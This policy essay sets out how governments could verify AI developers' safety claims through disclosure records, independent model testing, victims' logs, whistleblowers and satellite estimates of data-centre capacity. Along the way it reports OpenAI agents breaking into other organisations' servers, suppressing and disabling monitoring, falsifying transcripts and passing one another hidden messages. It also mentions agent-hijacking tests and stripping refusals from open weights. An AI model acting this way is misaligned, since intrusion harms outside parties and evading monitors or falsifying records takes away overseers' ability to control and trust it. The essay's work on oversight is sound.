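Developers deserve credit for much of what the public knows about these incidents. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the first serious flaw on 6 July, one day after finding out how far agents had compromised the system. Security researchers had long-established practices for reporting a software flaw to its maker, but none for reporting that an AI agent had entered someone else's server. This may explain why OpenAI took a day to report the flaw but a month to report the intrusion.

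By October OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, many of which the organisations might never have noticed themselves. Early that month it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure was against OpenAI's interest, because the company had claimed a month earlier, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, that it monitored and contained the model.

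Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government websites. The finding may well be correct, but nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the search, so officials cannot tell how often it would miss a real breach.

OpenAI also had to amend its first account of the Hugging Face attack, for instance by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. The blogger Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not evidence of failed reporting, as long as the company dates them and does not change its claims silently. He is right, and a regulator that wants early reports has to accept that some will be wrong.

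A government that relies on disclosures also has to be careful about punishment. OpenAI's email led to a parliamentary inquiry, a public apology and weeks of bad headlines, and another developer might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing. Penalties for hiding an incident need to be much heavier than those for reporting one late, or the companies that search hardest for incidents will fare worst. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, which would at least put competitors that disclose less under the same duty.

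### Counting the incidents a developer missed

A better record would state when each incident happened, when the first alert appeared, when someone with the authority to act understood it, and when the victim, the government and the public each learned of it. It would also name whoever found the incident and keep every correction. Readers could then easily see the gap in the Hugging Face case between the alert on 27 June and OpenAI's discovery on 19 July.

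In serious cases, officials would also need to know what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that independent investigators try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. It examined neither question during its own six days at OpenAI.

None of this would reveal incidents that a developer never found. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method would work here. A developer and an independent team would search the same logs separately, using the same definition of an incident. Suppose the developer found 60 incidents and the independent team found 50, 40 of them also on the developer's list. The developer would then have found 80 per cent of the independent team's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents,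 its 60 suggests a true total of about 75. The two lists together contain 70, so both missed roughly five.

With figures this small, the developer's real success rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent, but that is still a far better basis for a grade than officials have now. If only 20 incidents had matched, the rate would be 40 per cent and the estimated total 150, and officials would know to be very suspicious the next time the developer reported "not found".

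The method's estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same incidents, because their lists then overlap too much. OpenAI uses its own models to search its records, and METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records they examined. An independent team would need a different company's model or many more people.

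## What governments can learn without the developer's permission

An outside team can search a developer's logs for missed incidents only if the developer agrees or a law forces it to. But officials can gather some evidence without the developer's consent, a practice known as independent collection. They can buy an account, download a model, talk to the victims of an attack, listen to employees and photograph data centres from space. Each method works well for some questions but is of little use for others.

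### Testing a model as a customer

A tester with an ordinary account gets the same model as a criminal with one, so testing through an ordinary account is a good way to check safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with those of American models in the configuration that the public uses. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

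Customer accounts are less useful for measuring what a model can do. For the capability tests in the same report, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that customers cannot get, with the developers' filters off. Usage limits also hinder testing through accounts, as Charnock and colleagues warn, and testers have to wait until the model is on sale.

Customer access can still raise doubts about a company's score, as it did when Epoch AI retested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath.

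The developer still runs the service, so it could change the model between tests, or recognise a government account and treat it differently. Officials could reduce the second risk by using several accounts that don't identify them. They might then need a legal exemption, because developers' terms of use commonly forbid hacking.

### Downloading the model

Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. It never used Z.ai's own service, so the company could not watch the tests or alter the model. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

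In April CAISI (2026) tested another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 95% | 96% |
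| Hacking exercises (public) | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (private) | 60% | 44% |

The two models were nearly level on the science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind on the other three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the training data may have included material from public tests. The model may also be worse at puzzles and long tasks. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not choose them to fit the results.

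CAISI combined the scores by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. The eight-month gap is less certain than these scores suggest, because different tests could make it longer or shorter.

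CAISI has a stake in such comparisons too. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies a larger budget for CAISI partly by the need for American "dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI did report some results that favoured GLM-5.2. For example, none of 31 publicly known methods of hijacking an AI agent worked on it. Anyone can download the model and repeat CAISI's public tests, but outsiders have to trust CAISI on the private ones.

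Testers who have the weights can also investigate subjects the developer has avoided. Z.ai had published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks.

But CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals, which any attacker with the weights could do. It also relied on Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, on a prompt from Z.ai without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Testers who have a model's weights can still underestimate its abilities if they don't know how to get its best performance.

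Britain and the United States had less freedom in testing Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for releasing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only a selection of hacking tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in those tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a full attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts.

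AISI has estimated that downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By testing downloadable models, officials can therefore learn which capabilities attackers can already get for free, and roughly the minimum that the leading closed models can do. They learn almost nothing about whether a particular unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic is safe.

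### Logs that the developer does not control

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's server, the victim may have a record that the developer cannot edit. Hugging Face announced the July attack on its systems before OpenAI had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. Investigators can also use victims' records to check the developer's transcripts, which is useful because OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify some of them. If a transcript shows a harmless command but the victim's records show an attack, investigators know the transcript is wrong.

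However, victims can struggle to identify the attacker and may miss the attack, as Australian officials did with their Medicare portal. Victims may also play down an embarrassing breach or blame an AI agent for a mistake by their own staff.

Cloud companies rent computers to many AI developers and can usually see how much computing each one uses and how much data leaves its machines, but not what the model is doing. Some have invested in the developers they host, so officials should prefer the cloud companies' raw records to their assurances. A cloud company would usually need a legal basis to hand over a customer's records, and there seems to be no public example of a government relying on such records to assess an AI model.

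### Employees who come forward

An employee may know that the company dropped a test or that nobody reads a monitoring tool's alerts. American law gives uneven protection to employees who disclose such things. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it covers people who report inside their company only if they have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

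The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, also warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that existing whistleblower laws may not cover some safety concerns, especially outside California. Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill meant to fill this gap, when AIWI published its assessment in January.

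California's SB 53 requires anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Companies must also give whistleblowers monthly updates, report to their directors every quarter and remind staff of their rights every year. The law refers to "covered employees" who deal with critical safety risks, so protection may be less certain for an engineer on another team who discovers a problem.

OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy from three pages to 13 in January. AIWI considered it the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier developer, but OpenAI did not promise monthly updates or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

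AIWI cites research that more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most employees probably tell their employer first, so this does not prove that internal reporting is riskier.

Employees can mislead officials too. They may know only part of a project, repeat hearsay or want revenge on a manager. Officials would need to vet them, as intelligence services should have vetted Curveball, the Iraqi defector who invented claims about biological weapons. The public cannot easily judge what governments have learned from employees, because a good reporting channel keeps its informants' identities secret.

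### How Epoch AI estimates a data centre's capacity

A data centre that trains advanced models is too large to hide from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

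Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to turn such images into estimates. Researchers find a site through news reports, company statements or freshly cleared land. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Local permits can then show the owner, the number of planned buildings and the size of the generators.

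Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they can draw. Epoch AI compared hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

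At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Most estimates are less accurate. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of the total power per building from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. In its checks, the cooling model's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the comparison figures. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of those figures, so the checks probably overstate its accuracy somewhat.

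Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was unrealistic for its size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model does not cover them.

The next step is to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. It assumes that servers and other equipment raise the power needed per chip by a factor of about 1.74. If each chip drew 1,000 watts, for example, 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 chips. If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of up to 1.4, the true number could be anywhere from 41,000 to 80,000, even if the researchers had guessed the right chip.

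Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, but the true share could plausibly be between 30 and 78 per cent. Small sites are the most likely to be missing from the database.

### From electricity to a model's abilities

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If they ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ calculations. This roughly limits the size of any model Google could train there in that time.

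It does not show that Google trained one. The chips could have trained ten smaller models or answered customers' questions. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative", and rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. Even if officials knew how much computing went into a model, they could not work out whether it can design a pathogen or lies to its developers, because that also depends on the training data and methods.

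Physical evidence is better for questions about scale. It can reveal a large new site years before it is finished, or show that a company's building schedule has slipped. It could also help governments check compliance with an international agreement to limit AI computing.

Thermal imaging would be a poor check on a developer's promise to pause a training run. The images might show whether a site was still running, but the developer could use the idle chips to serve customers, and the site would then look much the same whether or not it had kept its promise.

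### What a government would need

- **Legal authority:** Officials need permission to test models in ways that developers' terms forbid, and a lawful way for victims and cloud companies to share their logs.
- **Technical staff:** Testers need to get the best out of unfamiliar models, and other specialists have to interpret images, permits and server logs.
- **Computing and secure facilities:** A large downloadable model needs expensive chips, while informants' names and dangerous test results need protection from theft.
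- **Public money:** An office that depends on developers' fees or free model access has a reason not to offend them.
- **Protection for informants:** Employees need a confidential channel to someone outside the company who understands the technology, and a remedy if they lose their jobs.
- **Validation:** Officials should test each method on cases with known answers, as CAISI did by reproducing Z.ai's scores. They should also record how often each method turns out to be wrong.

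Britain is closer to having all this than the United States is. But DSIT (2025) plans a flat budget for AISI until 2030, so inflation will reduce what the institute can buy.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30 | $10 million in the 2026 financial year; $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No separate figure in the budget request, which seeks 34 more posts |
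| Models or tests | More than 30 models tested | More than 40 evaluations completed |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

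By a rough calculation, $10 million would let CAISI run about 12 evaluations a year. Eight specialists working on one for three months, on the salaries in NIST's request, would cost about $430,000 with benefits. Computing might add $400,000, roughly the value of the free model access METR used in its Hugging Face investigation, which brings the total to about $830,000. Twelve evaluations would leave almost no money for building new tests or for any trials with human volunteers.

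NIST expects CAISI to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it. CAISI can meet those targets only if the administration lets it publish, because public money can protect testers from pressure by developers but not by politicians. Transformer reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from releasing model assessments in June, but CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI had stopped publishing research by November, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

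### Federally funded research centres as assessors

In the United States, existing federally funded research and development centres could do some of this work. They are run by universities or non-profits and do long-term research for a government sponsor. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the Department of Defense appoint some of the centres to assess the government's testing of frontier AI.

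The proposal responds to Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. She suggests four centres:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
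- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to covered models.

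An extra assessor would take time and money. Liu replies that the cost is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This argument is less convincing for staff than for buildings, because the staff may be busy with other projects. An additional review could also use up much of the 30 days that the order allows for early access.

The proposal would make the research centres financially independent of developers, but it would not give the centres a right to access unreleased models. A developer that refused to submit a model to the NSA could refuse the centres too. The centres would also depend on the Department of Defense, which might want to buy the models they were assessing. They would be a useful check on the government's judgment, but officials would still need other ways to get evidence.

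### Models that never leave the company

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it only for its own research until June, so nobody outside the company can buy or download it. Satellites show a busy data centre, but it would look the same if the company were running older models. If the model deceives its developers or tampers with its successor, outsiders may see no sign of it.

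In 2026, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for about two months when Hugging Face caught them. Until then, probably only an employee could have warned a government.

For models used only inside a company, governments mostly have to rely on willing employees, evaluators the company lets in, or powers to compel records, and better satellites would not change this. Information that governments collect independently can help them use those powers well, for example by giving an inspector the date of a suspicious connection to look for in the company's logs.

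### Cost, security, surveillance and cooperation

Some of this is inexpensive. At $100 per square kilometre, monthly images of a four-square-kilometre site would cost $4,800 a year. Fifty such sites would cost $240,000, plus analysts' salaries. Testing downloadable models costs much more, but governments need to do it anyway, because attackers can use those models whether or not their developers cooperate with governments.

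The security objection is more serious, because an office that held informants' names, unreported software flaws and methods for defeating safeguards would be an obvious target for spies. It could limit the damage from a theft by keeping these records on separate systems and deleting what it no longer needed. Downloadable models add less risk, since their weights are already public.

Citizens also have good reason to worry about a government that secretly watches domestic companies. A programme that began with satellite images could expand into reading employees' messages or recruiting informants. A civilian body could run the programme under published rules that limited it to public information, ordinary purchases and evidence that people volunteered. Officials who wanted private messages would have to ask a court. These limits would make the programme less effective but more acceptable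 to companies and their staff.

Developers might cooperate less if governments collected information independently. A company that suspected its staff of talking to officials could tell them less, which would make its own safety work harder. OpenAI kept giving AISI early access after AISI had named it in a critical report, which is some evidence that developers can tolerate outside scrutiny. A developer whose claims were accurate would also benefit if officials could confirm them independently. But the companies have not faced a government programme of this kind, so nobody knows how they would react.

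### Which methods can check a developer's answer

| Question for the developer | Best check without its permission | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do the public model's safeguards work? | Tests through ordinary accounts | The developer may change the model, or testers may miss a rare failure |
| Could the public model help an attacker if its safeguards failed? | Tests through ordinary accounts, with downloadable models as a rough guide | Safeguards may hide its real ability |
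| Is a downloadable model as capable or as safe as claimed? | Tests on the government's own computers | Testers may fail to draw out its full ability |
| Have the company's agents attacked anyone? | Logs from victims and cloud companies | Victims may not notice, or may not know whose agent it was |
| Did the company drop or hide a bad test result? | Disclosures by employees | The employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story |
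| How much computing could the company use? | Satellite images, permits and chip purchases | The estimate may be wrong, or another company may use the site |
| Has the company paused a training run? | Disclosures by employees | Power use may stay the same if the chips do other work |
| Does an unreleased model deceive its developers? | Disclosures by employees | The staff may not have noticed |
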